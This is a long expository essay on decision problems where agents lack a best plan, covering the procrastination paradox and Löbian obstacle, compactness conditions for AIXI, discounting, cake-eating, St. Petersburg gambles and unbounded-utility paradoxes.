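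In the formal version, the agent presses the button by default and chooses an alternative only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. The argument for doing nothing assumes that whatever the agent's later version proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, rules out this assumption even though the later version uses the same rules of proof. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can show that its own proof of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove that statement.

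If a system could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true whenever the system proves it, it could prove this about "0 = 1" too. Since it can also prove that "0 = 1" is false, it could prove that it never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system with enough arithmetic can prove this about itself only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the agent's proof that it can safely do nothing doesn't show that doing nothing is safe.

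Without the assumption, the argument for waiting fails and the agent presses the button. But it also can't approve an obviously harmless change to its own program, because it can't prove that the new version's conclusions will be true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution must not bring back the procrastination paradox.

The button problem resembles the waiting problem, but it has a best option. Pressing the button at any step is worth 1 and never pressing it is worth 0, so the agent can do no better than pressing it now. The agent fails because it is wrong about what it will do later. In the waiting problem, an agent can know what it will do under every plan and still have no best plan.

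The two problems therefore need different remedies. Accepting an ε-optimal plan solves the waiting problem for practical purposes, but it doesn't help with the button, because the agent believes it loses nothing by not pressing it now. Correcting that belief is enough to make the agent press the button, but in the waiting problem, an agent with accurate beliefs about itself still has to choose between acting at step 100 and acting at step 101. An agent can also make both mistakes together, if it waits for a higher payoff because it wrongly expects to act at the next step.

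The paradox is a useful test of a method of reasoning, even though no real machine has infinitely many chances to press a button, because a method that fails the test can prove something false about the agent's own future. If the agent knows which step is the last, its argument for waiting can be sound, since the final version will have to press the button and the earlier versions can rely on that. Fallenstein and Soares add that the problem isn't limited to formal proofs. A system by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, runs into almost the same paradox.

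Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, each version of the agent uses a slightly weaker proof system than the one before, so it can trust its successor without having to trust itself. But an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites.

The second solution allows endless rewrites, but each version of the agent trusts the next only about claims that something checkable holds up to every future time, such as "up to time t, the machine has not destroyed the world". If such a claim is false, a finite record will eventually show it. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not qualify, because no finite record can refute it. With discounting, everything after a given date can add only a limited amount to the agent's total, and that amount shrinks as the date gets later. The agent can therefore turn a comparison of two plans' totals into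 claims of the permitted kind. The proof systems in this solution prove only true statements, so if nobody ever presses the button, none of them can prove that someone will.

Later work has looked for other safe forms of self-trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when applied to agents that can reason about themselves, and proposes two alternatives. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, roughly speaking, trusts its future probabilities to be accurate. The reasoner makes an exception for paradoxical statements about those probabilities, where it can expect its future self to be wrong.

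## Conditions that guarantee a best plan

Changing the payoffs or the menu can give an agent a best plan in the waiting problem, but knowing exactly what it will do later doesn't. The standard test for whether a best option exists is the extreme value theorem, under which a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. In a decision problem, the set is the agent's menu and the function gives the value of each option.

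### Compact menus and continuous values

A menu is compact if every infinite sequence of its options has a subsequence that converges to an option on the menu. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact menu. If we remove 1, the menu is no longer compact, because the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converges to 1, which is no longer on the menu. Values are continuous if, whenever a sequence of options converges to an option, their values converge to that option's value.

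The proof starts with a sequence of options whose values approach the supremum. Because the menu is compact, a subsequence converges to an option x that the agent can choose. Because values are continuous, the value of x equals the supremum, so x is a best option. The same reasoning shows that the values can't rise without limit, since they would have to approach the finite value of x. Every finite menu is compact, because any infinite sequence of its options must repeat at least one of them infinitely often.

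The number-naming problem doesn't meet the compactness condition, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3 and so on converges to a whole number. It does meet the continuity condition. Different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, so a sequence of them can converge to a whole number only by eventually repeating it forever.

The waiting problem has a compact menu but does not meet the continuity condition. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) treat two plans as close if they first differ at a late step. By this measure, the plans "act at step 1", "act at step 2" and so on converge to "never act", which is also on the menu. Their values rise towards 1, but never acting is worth 0.

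We could instead treat every pair of plans as equally far apart. Values would then be continuous for the same reason as in the number-naming problem, but the menu would no longer be compact. No measure of closeness can make the values continuous and the menu compact at the same time, because the theorem would then guarantee a best plan, and there isn't one.

A problem can fail the test and still have a best option. For example, the button problem has the same kind of jump as the waiting problem, but pressing the button now is a best option.

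### Plans for a universal agent

The theorem also applies to agents that know almost nothing about their surroundings. The best-known model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, and updates these probabilities as it acts and observes. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, another agent may get more reward in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward given AIXI's initial probabilities.

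That description assumes that some policy has the highest expected reward. This needs a proof because a universal agent has infinitely many policies and an endless future. Lattimore and Hutter prove it for agents with finitely many possible actions and observations at each step.

The proof that the policies form a compact set starts with any infinite sequence of policies. There are only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of the policies share the same one, and we keep those. There are also only finitely many ways to respond to what the agent might observe next, so infinitely many of the remaining policies agree on those responses too. Continuing in this way gives a complete policy, and the original sequence contains policies that agree with it for as many steps as we like. In the waiting problem, we keep the plans that wait at step 1, then those that also wait at step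 2, and so on, which gives the plan that never acts.

The procedure can fail at the first step if the agent has infinitely many actions, because each policy in the sequence might start with a different one. Lattimore and Hutter note that without finite sets of actions and observations they would have to settle for ε-optimal policies. Discounting doesn't help when no single action is best. An agent that names a number n once and immediately receives 1 − 1/n has no best choice, however little it cares about the future. Feinberg reports in *Total Reward Criteria* that discounted problems with bounded rewards and countably many states still have a stationary ε-optimal policy for every positive ε.

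A set of infinitely many actions can still be compact. The permitted choices in Hordijk's three-state problem form a compact set, and the problem lacks a best policy only because the expected reward drops suddenly at the limit.

Feinberg also credits Blackwell and Krylov with proving that a best stationary policy exists when there are finitely many states and actions. This result does not cover the waiting problem, which has infinitely many states because the payoff depends on the step number and each step is therefore a new state.

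### Goals that reach into the endless future

AIXI maximizes a stream of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to agents that assign a utility to each complete history of actions and observations, so an agent could have preferences about how events unfold without receiving a reward signal. The paper shows that such an agent has an optimal policy if its utility function is continuous.

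Utility is continuous if, for every history, the gap between the highest and lowest utility still possible after the first n steps shrinks to zero as n grows. Because the histories form a compact set, it follows that for any margin, such as 0.01, there is a date after which nothing can change utility by more than that margin, whatever happened before. Two policies that agree until that date have expected utilities within that margin of each other, which is the continuity the theorem requires.

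Their Example 15 shows that a goal without this property can lack an optimal policy. It restates the waiting problem, with action 1 for acting and action 0 for waiting. After a million steps of action 0, the agent could still earn almost 1 or nothing, and the gap between these outcomes never shrinks, however long the agent waits.

Many natural goals violate continuity. A robot's goal of returning to its base infinitely often is one example, because any finite record leaves both success and failure possible. Wyeth and Hutter observe that such goals, which depend only on the endless future, often have no optimal policy. Continuity also rules out unbounded utilities, because a continuous function on a compact set has a highest and a lowest value. With unbounded utilities, a universal agent's expected utility may be undefined.

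For agents that add up rewards, Lattimore and Hutter require that the expected reward still to come under each policy shrink to zero over time. They intend this condition to cover undiscounted problems too, but as stated it is too weak. Every plan in the undiscounted waiting problem satisfies it, because a plan earns nothing after the step at which it acts, yet no plan is best. The proof requires a bound on late rewards that holds for all policies at once.

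When rewards are bounded, discounting limits how much later rewards can add to the total. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent multiplies the reward at step t by 0.99^t. Everything after step 1,000 can then add at most about 0.004. If rewards instead grow as fast as the discount shrinks them, the agent again has no best plan, as in Hordijk and Tijms's example.

### A best plan that no program can find

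The theorem guarantees that a best policy exists but doesn't give a way to find it. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI's main difficulty is that it is not computable. Wyeth and Hutter ask how much a program could work out about the value of the best policy, and the answer depends on how the agent treats gaps in its own predictions.

These gaps arise because some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. In one interpretation, the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose another, in which the agent doesn't know what comes next and assumes the worst continuation.

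Whether an ending is treated as death or as ignorance can reverse the ranking of two policies. In one of their examples, a cautious action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2^t. If an ending means death, always being cautious is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If an ending means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, because no lower reward exists in this example. That adds another 2/3 to the risky policy, making it the better one at 4/3.

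Wyeth and Hutter prove that, under the ignorance interpretation, a program can approximate the optimal value from below if utility is continuous and a program can also approximate utility from below. The program evaluates more and more policies in parallel, improves its estimate of each, and keeps the highest estimate so far, which rises towards the optimal value but never exceeds it. The program has no matching estimate from above, so it doesn't show how close the current estimate is to the optimal value.

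Under the death interpretation, even this can fail when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter say their result doesn't directly improve on Leike and Hutter's earlier result about AIXI. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on an ε-optimal policy, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

### How a discount factor chooses the date

Discounting changes the waiting problem's payoff at step t to γ^t(1 − 1/t). Waiting now raises 1 − 1/t but lowers γ^t. Step t + 1 beats step t when γ·t/(t + 1) is greater than (t − 1)/t. Multiplying both sides by t(t + 1) gives γt² > t² − 1, which holds exactly when t is less than 1/√(1 − γ).

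If γ is 0.99, this threshold is 10. Waiting improves the result until step 10, steps 10 and 11 tie at about 0.814, and every later step is worse. If γ is 0.9999, the threshold is 100, and steps 100 and 101 tie at about 0.980. If γ is 0.9, the threshold is between 3 and 4, so step 4 is the only best step.

The original goal, 1 − 1/t, is the same in all these cases and only the discount factor changes, so the discount factor determines when the agent acts. An agent that acts at step 1/√(1 − γ) falls √(1 − γ) short of the original goal's ceiling. That shortfall is 0.1 when γ is 0.99, 0.01 when γ is 0.9999, and 0.001 when γ is 0.999999. Choosing a discount factor is therefore a less obvious way of choosing ε.

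Sometimes the discount factor describes the agent's situation. Lattimore and Hutter mention that an agent might discount because it has a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of dying at each step. If the owner of the everlasting wine has a 1 per cent chance of dying each day, a discount factor of 0.99 reflects that risk, and the best day to drink follows from the facts. But if the owner is immortal and doesn't mind waiting, the discount factor adds a preference for drinking sooner that wasn't part of the original goal.

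Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't produce a best plan for the original problem. As γ approaches 1, the best date to act moves later without limit, so the best plans converge to never acting, which earns nothing.

### Last days, grids and added limits

A deadline also guarantees a best plan. If the agent must act by step T, it should act at step T and receive 1 − 1/T. This is reasonable if the deadline is real. Otherwise, T has the same role as ε did, and the agent ignores every opportunity after step T. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a fixed lifetime keeps an agent's plans consistent over time but must be known in advance.

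The last step the agent cares about must also stay fixed. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one, in a problem where acting pays 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At step 1 it plans to act at step 2. At step 2 it also cares about step 3, where acting pays more, so it postpones again, and it keeps doing this forever and gets nothing.

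An agent that foresees these changes of mind can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter find two stable patterns, one in which the agent acts at odd-numbered steps and one in which it acts at even-numbered steps. In the second pattern, the agent waits at step 1 because it expects to act at step 2. At step 2 it acts, because it expects to wait at step 3 and doesn't care about step 4. It receives 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the first pattern. The agent stops waiting only because it is short-sighted, since its goal gives it no reason to prefer 2/3 to the larger payoffs available later.

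Economists often solve a problem up to a last day T and then let T grow. Cai and Nitta (2013), in *The "Eating up" Assumption, Transversality Conditions, and Steady States*, give a condition under which the limit of these solutions is optimal for the problem with no last day. Roughly, as T grows, the gap between what the best plan for T days earns and what the limit plan earns by day T must shrink to zero. The ordinary waiting problem doesn't meet this condition. The best plan for T days earns 1 − 1/T, while the limit plan never acts and earns 0, so the gap approaches 1.

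Cai and Nitta compare plans by assuming that doomsday arrives on day T and that people then consume whatever stock is left. Under this assumption, an owner of the everlasting wine who never opens the bottle gets credit for drinking it on doomsday. The loss is then zero for every T, and never opening the bottle counts as optimal. The assumption makes sense for a world that will end on an unknown day with a little warning, but in a world that never ends, it gives the owner credit for wine that is never drunk.

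Restricting the agent to a finite grid of options is simpler. If it may act only at steps 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, it should act at step 1,000. This leaves the goal unchanged, but the agent has a best option only because it ignores other options it actually has, and whoever draws up the grid determines when it acts.

We could also make the payoffs discrete. If the agent rounds them to two decimal places, every step from 200 onwards counts as 1.00 and ties for best. The agent then ignores differences it used to care about, much like one that accepts any ε-optimal plan. Rounding doesn't help with the number-naming problem, because the payoffs rise without limit.

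The last repair adds the missing limit to the menu. If an agent's options are worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, adding an option worth exactly 1 makes the menu compact and gives it a best option. But the agent can choose that option only if it exists in the world. In the waiting problem, the limit is already on the menu as "never act", so the repair would have to raise its value from 0 to 1. An agent with that goal would rank never tasting the wine as the best option. In the number-naming problem, the added option would be infinity, and the agent would need a theory of infinite utilities to compare gambles that involve it.

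### Eating a cake over endless days

Economists study a version of the waiting problem in which the agent divides a resource over time. The agent has one cake that never spoils and can eat any amount of it on each of infinitely many days. *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2015) reports the standard results, which go back to work by David Gale in 1967. There is exactly one best plan if the agent discounts the future, but none if every day counts equally.

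Each extra bite on the same day gives less pleasure than the one before, so if someone eats more cake on Monday than on Tuesday, moving a little from Monday to Tuesday increases the total pleasure. A best plan would therefore have to provide the same amount every day. But any fixed positive amount uses up the cake after finitely many days, and the only other equal plan is to eat nothing, which is worse than eating some, so no plan is best.

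Suppose that eating a fraction c of the cake in a day gives c/(1 + c) units of pleasure. Eating it all at once gives 1/2. Spreading it evenly over two days gives 2/3, over ten days about 0.91, and over N days N/(N + 1). No plan reaches 1, because each portion gives fewer units of pleasure than the fraction eaten. As the eater spreads the cake over more days, the plans converge to eating nothing, which is worth 0. As in the waiting problem, the set of plans is compact but their value is discontinuous.

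Mitra and Sorger use pleasure functions that let total pleasure grow without limit. If a day's pleasure is the square root of the amount eaten, dividing the cake evenly over 100 days gives 10 units of pleasure, and dividing it over 10,000 days gives 100. With a discount factor of γ, the best plan is to eat the fraction 1 − γ² of the remaining cake each day. When γ is 0.99, that is about 2 per cent a day, and half the cake is gone after 35 days. When γ is 0.9999, it is 0.02 per cent a day, and eating half the cake takes more than nine years.

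Many economists and philosophers object to discounting when the days stand for generations. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, quote Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called it "ethically indefensible". Discounting can also have consequences few people would choose. According to *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism*, if production depends on an exhaustible resource such as oil, any constant positive discount rate eventually drives consumption towards zero, even where people could maintain a steady level forever.

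Jonsson and Voorneveld use discounting only to compare plans. They check whether the discounted difference between two plans stays at or above zero as γ approaches 1. In the limit, this treats any two generations equally. It can also rank some pairs that older methods leave unranked, including pairs left unranked by Gale's "catching-up" criterion, which compares running totals over longer and longer periods. In the waiting problem, it correctly ranks every later date above every earlier one, and never acting below every date after step 1. Because it keeps the original goal, it doesn't produce a best plan.

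Even without discounting, a best plan can exist for each agent when agents compete. Mitra and Sorger show that two or more people sharing the cake can reach a stable outcome if their pleasure doesn't level off too quickly as they eat more. Suppose there are two eaters and a day's pleasure is the amount eaten raised to the power 2/3. In equilibrium, each eats about 38 per cent of the remaining cake every day. Neither gains by eating more slowly, because the other would take 38 per cent of whatever was saved. Almost 99 per cent of the cake is gone after three days, although both would get far more pleasure if they agreed to make it last.

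## Unbounded utilities and gambles better than all their outcomes

The wine's owner and the cake eater have no best plan, but they can assign a numerical value to every plan and tell which of any two is better. An agent can lose even that ability if its utility is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. It may face a gamble whose value it can't express as a number, or have reason to prefer each of two gambles to the other.

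Arntzenius and colleagues describe Methuselah, whose utility is unbounded. For any chance p above zero, he prefers chance p of living n more years to a dollar for certain, provided that n is large enough. If the dollar is worth one unit to him, some lifespan must be worth more than 1/p units. Because p can be as small as we like, his utility has no upper limit. This preference is not obviously foolish, and they want decision theory to allow it. The difficulties appear when he considers gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

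### The St. Petersburg gamble

The best-known gamble of this kind is the St. Petersburg gamble. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, introduce it with the example of Lin, who values each additional dollar equally and judges any gamble with finitely many outcomes by its expected value. A seller offers her a ticket and will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if the first toss is heads, $4 if the first heads comes on the second toss, $8 if on the third, and so on.

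To find out what the ticket is worth, Lin considers a version that pays nothing if the first n tosses are all tails. Its expected value is (1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + ..., with n terms of $1 each, so it is worth n dollars. The full ticket never pays less than this version and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n dollars. This is true for every n, so Lin should give up any finite sum for the ticket. Yet the ticket pays $16 or less fifteen times out of sixteen, and if she pays a million dollars for it, she gets her money back only if the first 19 tosses are all tails, which has a chance of one in 524,288.

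Russell and Isaacs argue that the ticket isn't worth an infinite amount either. The ticket is sure to pay a finite sum. If Lin has something she values more than every finite sum (they suggest true love), keeping it is certain to turn out better than taking the ticket. So the ticket is better than every finite sum but worse than anything that is better than every finite sum, and therefore no outcome is worth exactly as much as the ticket. Adding infinite or other exotic utilities doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to each new value.

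Two assumptions are enough to put Lin in this position. She values finite gambles by their expectation, and she prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to pay at least as much and might pay more, even when there are infinitely many possible payments.

A gamble can be even harder to rank when it includes losses as well as gains. Suppose the ticket pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, costs its holder $4 if it comes on the second, pays $8 on the third, costs $16 on the fourth, and so on. The terms of the expected value are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Lin therefore can't use expected value to judge whether this ticket is better than no ticket.

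### Two tickets to paradise

Arntzenius and colleagues' puzzle "Two tickets to paradise" adds a loss to John Broome's version of the two-envelope paradox. Bill, whose utility is simply money, owns a lottery ticket, A. It will be worth $1 with probability 1/8, $2 with probability 7/32, $4 with probability 21/128, and so on. After $2, each prize is twice the one before and three quarters as likely, so the expected value is infinite.

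Before the draw, the lottery officials offer Bill another ticket, B, in exchange for A and a one-cent fee. If A turns out to be worth $1, B will be worth $2. Otherwise B will be worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. If A is worth $4, for example, B is worth $8 or $2, and its expected value is 32/7, or about $4.57. B's expected value is $1 higher than A's value if A is worth $1, and a seventh higher otherwise. Since B has the higher expected value whatever A turns out to be worth, Bill pays the cent and swaps.

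The officials now offer him a ticket for another cent that is related to B in the same way that B was related to A. He accepts for the same reason and receives ticket A, so he has paid two cents to get back the ticket he started with.

The officials haven't cheated, because the two tickets are symmetrical. For instance, the chance that A is worth $4 and B $8 equals the chance that A is worth $8 and B $4. If we group the possibilities in such pairs, the average gain from swapping A for B is zero in every pair. If we group them by the value of A, the average gain is positive in every group, and if we group them by the value of B, it is negative in every group. With finitely many possibilities, the grouping could not affect the total. Suppose the prizes stopped at $1,024. Someone whose ticket was worth $1,024 could only swap it for one worth $512, and the expected loss from this case would exactly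 cancel the expected gains at all the smaller prizes. Without a top prize, there is no such loss to cancel those gains.

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a game in which nobody has to compare two tickets that both have infinite expected value, which one might blame Bill for doing. Two friends agree to share their winnings and go into separate rooms. One learns the value of A and may pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. The other learns the value of B and may pay a cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B. Each knows one ticket's value, so each faces a gamble with at most two possible outcomes and a finite, positive expected gain. Both pay, their winnings cancel, and together they are two cents poorer. As with Eve, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that neither friend has reasoned badly, but that they lack a way to bind themselves beforehand.

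### Preferring each ticket to the other

Russell and Isaacs are less forgiving. In their story, Lin has a St. Petersburg ticket and sees an advertisement offering $100 plus another such ticket, played with a different coin, in exchange for hers. The ride there costs $50, less than the $100 on offer, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has turned out to be worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without trading, $50 poorer than if she had never left. She would have done the same after any other result, since every result is finite.

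Her preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a question has finitely or countably many possible answers, and an agent would weakly prefer one option to another whichever answer it learned. The principle requires the agent to weakly prefer that option now, and to strictly prefer it now if the agent would strictly prefer it after learning at least one answer with positive probability. If Lin learns what the first ticket pays, she will prefer the second, and if she learns what the second pays, she will prefer the first. The principle therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other.

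Russell and Isaacs argue against restricting the principle to questions with finitely many answers, because the main arguments for the finite version don't depend on the number of answers. An agent that violates either version will sometimes pay to avoid free information, or reject the advice of a friend who shares its aims and knows more than it does. They also distinguish Lin's case from Satan's apple. Eve can't be blamed merely for choosing a dominated set of pieces, because every set is dominated. Lin could have stayed at home, which was better than the trip and wasn't dominated by anything.

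That is a good reason not to treat all infinite puzzles alike. It doesn't rebut the view of Arntzenius and colleagues that a series of individually rational choices can end badly without the agent being at fault. But Russell and Isaacs point out that this defence would also excuse agents who violate the finite version, which most decision theorists accept.

The same conflict arises for any gamble that is better than every outcome it could produce. Once the agent learns the outcome, it will always prefer an unplayed copy of the gamble to that outcome. By the principle, it should then prefer the copy to the original even before it learns the outcome, although the two gambles are identical.

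Russell and Isaacs also identify which preferences avoid the conflict. They call one gamble at least twice as good as another, relative to some baseline, if a 50-50 chance of the first gamble or the baseline is at least as good as getting the second for certain. Their condition, Limitedness, rules out any endless series of gambles each at least twice as good as the one before. They show that, for complete and transitive preferences, Limitedness and the usual independence axiom for finite gambles are together equivalent to a version of the Countable Sure Thing Principle for probability distributions.

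Limitedness allows infinite differences in value. In one example, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and she prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the certainty of the park. The aquarium is infinitely better for her than the park, but her preferences satisfy Limitedness because the improvements soon come to an end. An endless series of improvements causes the trouble, even if every value in the series is finite.

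Yet Methuselah's preferences violate Limitedness, because he would trade any finite lifespan for a gamble that is certain to give him some finite lifespan. Russell and Isaacs admit that those preferences seem fine. They conclude that there are strong arguments for both the principle and the preferences, and that "we're not sure what to think".

### A contradiction from preferences alone

In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that a contradiction follows even without a utility function, and without assuming that preferences are complete or transitive. His first argument uses three conditions:

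- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline, an outcome better than it, and an endless series of further outcomes, each so good that an even chance of it (and otherwise the baseline) is better than the previous outcome for certain.
- Dominance: if we replace every part of a gamble with something the agent prefers, it prefers the new gamble, even if there are infinitely many parts.

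Suppose the outcomes are extra years of life, and an agent prefers one extra year to none, a 50% chance of three years to one year for certain, a 50% chance of nine years to three for certain, and so on. Each outcome of the following gamble can then be replaced with something better.

| Extra years | Chance | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 year for certain |
| 1 | 1/3 | an even chance of 3 years or none |
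| 3 | 1/6 | an even chance of 9 years or none |
| 9 | 1/12 | an even chance of 27 years or none |
| 27, 81 and so on | half the previous chance each time | an even chance of three times as many years or none |

By Dominance, the agent prefers the gamble with the replacements. In that gamble, one year has a chance of 1/3, because it replaced the outcome of no extra years. Three years has half the 1/3 chance that one year had before, or 1/6, nine years has half of 1/6, or 1/12, and so on. The outcomes other than zero had a total chance of 2/3, and half of that now leads to no extra years, so no extra years has a chance of 1/3. These are the chances we started with, so the agent prefers the gamble to itself, which violates Antisymmetry.

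A defender of unbounded utility could give up Dominance for infinite mixtures, as some already do for other reasons. Christiano's stronger argument makes this harder by assuming less about mixtures. It requires only that a gamble is at least as good as a fixed outcome if every part of the gamble is, and at most as good if every part is. But it also assumes transitivity and utilities that are unbounded in both directions, so that for every gain, some loss outweighs it at half the probability, and vice versa.

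Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The agent gains 1 unit if this happens on the first toss, loses 2 on the second, gains 7 on the third, loses 14 on the fourth, gains 31 on the fifth, and so on. We can pair the first toss with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. If the first heads falls in a given pair, it is twice as likely to be on the earlier toss as on the later one. The first pair is therefore worth (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 2) = 0, the second is worth (2/3 × 7) − (1/3 × 14) = 0, and every later pair is also worth 0. So the whole gamble can't be better than 0.

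Now suppose we leave the first toss by itself and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. The first toss is worth 1. The first pair is worth −(2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 7) = 1, the second is worth −(2/3 × 14) + (1/3 × 31) = 1, and every later pair is also worth 1. So the gamble must be at least as good as 1. By transitivity, 0 is at least as good as 1, which contradicts the agent's preference for 1.

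When good outcomes are unbounded but bad ones are not, Christiano derives a contradiction from transitivity, a weak form of Dominance, and the condition that a mixture of a better and a worse gamble lies strictly between them. Without the last condition, an agent could avoid the contradiction by treating all gambles with infinite expected value as equally good. It would then be indifferent between a St. Petersburg ticket and an even chance of getting one.

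These arguments all assume that the agent has preferences over gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Someone who denies this can keep unbounded utility for finite gambles without contradiction. But the agent's beliefs must then never amount to a gamble with infinitely many outcomes. This requirement is hard to meet, because someone seriously considering how large the universe might be, or how many people might ever live, can list possibilities without end.

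### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Restricting the agent to finite gambles doesn't remove every difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormously better. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

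Suppose an agent is certain of ten more good years and can trade them for a 99 per cent chance of a hundred. Each further trade also multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.99. After a thousand trades, the agent has about a one in 23,000 chance of 10^1001 years, and more trades bring the chance as close to zero as we like. An agent that refuses one of these trades, however large the new prize, is timid. An agent that accepts them all and has transitive preferences prefers the last gamble to its ten certain years, so it is reckless.

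An agent that maximizes the expected value of an unbounded utility is reckless. This is hard to accept but not contradictory, because each gamble in the chain has only two outcomes. To derive a contradiction like Christiano's from recklessness, one must also combine infinitely many of these gambles into one and apply a form of dominance to the mixture. Ruling out gambles with infinitely many outcomes therefore avoids Christiano's contradiction, but the agent must still be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

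Capping utility, the usual way to avoid recklessness, also faces an objection. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that avoiding recklessness makes choices depend strangely on distant times and places. If each extra life matters less as the total number of good lives rises, an agent deciding whether to take a risk to save people here may first have to ask how many people lived in another galaxy long ago.

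### A universal agent's own beliefs

Lin could avoid her troubles if nobody ever sold St. Petersburg tickets. A universal agent such as AIXI can't rely on this, because it considers some computable environments with enormous utility. Its expected utility is finite only if the probabilities of these environments fall fast enough as the utilities grow.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves, for a simple case, that expected utilities don't converge if utility is computable and unbounded. The agent enters a number, the environment returns another, and the agent's utility depends on the number returned. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its data. These probabilities may fall quickly along the list of hypotheses, but they must be bounded below by a positive computable function.

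The proof takes a list of all computer programs and uses the largest number that any of the first j programs returns. This record exceeds any function a computer can calculate, such as 2^(2^j), for infinitely many j. For each program that returns a number, there is also a hypothesis on which the environment has behaved as observed so far and will next return something whose utility or disutility is at least that number. Writing this hypothesis as a program requires only a routine change to the original program, so its probability can't fall faster than some computable rate. The utilities grow faster than any such rate, so infinitely many hypotheses contribute at least 1 in size to the expected utility, and the sum can't converge to a finite value. A computable utility function therefore gives finite expected utilities in this setting only if it is bounded.

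de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly and compare whole policies. Utility now depends on the endless sequence of the agent's perceptions. It must be computably unbounded, which means roughly that a program can find, for any number, a finite series of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility. If utility is computably unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is computably unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

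The result covers every policy because the environments in the proof deliver the same fixed series of perceptions whatever the agent does. Experience doesn't help, since after any finite history infinitely many such environments still fit everything the agent has seen. Unlike in the number-naming problem, expected utility here gives the agent no reason to prefer any policy to any other.

The proof assumes that utility depends only on perceptions, which de Blanc calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. It is like assuming that people care about how their family and friends appear to them, not about the family and friends themselves. Without this assumption, de Blanc says, whether expected utilities are finite depends on the particular utility function.

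Much of the argument still holds when utility also depends on the agent's actions, as in the model by Wyeth and Hutter. Once we fix a computable policy, the agent's perceptions determine its actions, so the same proof works whenever a program can find perceptions that give that policy arbitrarily high utility. The proof fails if the policy itself limits the utility. For example, an agent whose utility is the first number it names has an unbounded utility function, but the policy of naming 1,000 is worth exactly 1,000. This is the number-naming problem, in which every policy has a definite value but none is best.

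If the agent cares about things it will never observe, such as the number of happy people in distant galaxies, de Blanc's theorem doesn't apply directly. The hypotheses would have to describe those people as well as the agent's perceptions. But if the agent assigns probabilities to such worlds based only on how complicated they are to describe, utility still seems to grow faster than probability shrinks. A short program can specify an enormous number, and a slightly longer one can specify a world with that many happy people. To keep its expected utility finite, the agent would need a further reason to think large worlds improbable.

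De Blanc also gives an unbounded, uncomputable utility function with a finite expected value. It sets the utility of a series of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. High utility then requires a long program, so utility can't grow faster than probability shrinks. In de Blanc's sample distribution, the ith program has weight 1/2^i, while the utility it can produce grows only about as fast as the logarithm of i, so the expected utility is finite.

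This example depends on the choice of weights. Suppose instead that a program's weight halves with each extra binary digit in its length, as in the standard definition of AIXI. There are about 2^k numbers with k binary digits, and the environments that simply display one of them have a total weight of roughly 1/k². Most of these numbers have a complexity of about k, so together they add roughly 1/k to the expected utility. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite limit, so the expected utility is infinite after all.

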